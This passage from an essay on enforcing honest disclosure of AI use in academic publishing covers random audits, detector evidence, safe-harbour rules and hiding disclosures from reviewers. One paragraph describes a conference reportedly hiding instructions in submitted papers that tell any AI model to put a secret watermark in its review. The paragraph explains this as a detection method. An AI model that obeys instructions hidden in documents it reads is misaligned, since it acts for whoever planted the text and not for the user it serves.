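Random audits would avoid selecting people by their writing style. A journal could choose 100 of its 5,000 papers each year, ask the authors for notes and drafts, and have them explain how they developed the argument. At two hours per paper, this would take 200 hours. If auditors found false disclosure statements in 10 of the 100, the journal could estimate that roughly 4% to 16% of all its papers had one, not counting any the auditors missed.

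Audits alone would deter few people. If a journal audited 2% of papers and detected half of the false statements in them, the chance of being caught would be 1%. Deterrence would then require a very severe penalty, which is hard to justify when the evidence is uncertain.

Other records can help auditors choose where to look. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) compared detector results with American candidates' spending reports. Among 129 candidates whose reports pointed to AI tools, detectors found AI content from only 54%. Some of the others may have bought the tools for different work, so an invoice can justify further questions but can't prove that a statement was false.

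Conferences can also check for AI-written reviews by hiding instructions in the papers they send to reviewers. According to Saha and colleagues, ICML 2026 did this, telling any AI model to put a secret watermark in its review. The method doesn't rely on writing style, and the organisers can calculate how often the watermark would appear by chance. It works only if the reviewer gives the file to a model that follows the instructions.

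Penalties should apply to false statements about AI use, not to permitted use. A form could ask, "Did AI write the first draft of any section?" Asking about "substantial" use would leave more room for honest mistakes. An author whose first draft included a section written by AI would comply by answering yes and commit an offence by knowingly answering no, however many words the model contributed. The publisher would still need evidence, but it would not have to decide afterwards how much AI use was too much.

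A safe harbour would go further by promising that nobody will face an official penalty for AI use that they disclose accurately and on time. Authors would remain responsible for errors. The Associated Press cut ties with Narciso Contreras after he admitted an edit that nobody had caught, which shows why such a promise matters. A safe harbour can't stop readers from thinking less of someone who used AI.

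Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend hiding disclosures of AI language help from reviewers, as do Hosseini and colleagues. Journals that did this could further reduce what authors lose by disclosing. In the formula, halving that loss has the same effect as doubling the penalty, without making a wrongful accusation more damaging.

Disclosure can also protect honest authors. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that if a detector wrongly flags a paper, a statement made at submission is evidence of what the authors did. The statement has to describe that particular paper to be useful, so an author who pasted in the same paragraphs as 94 others would have little evidence to offer.
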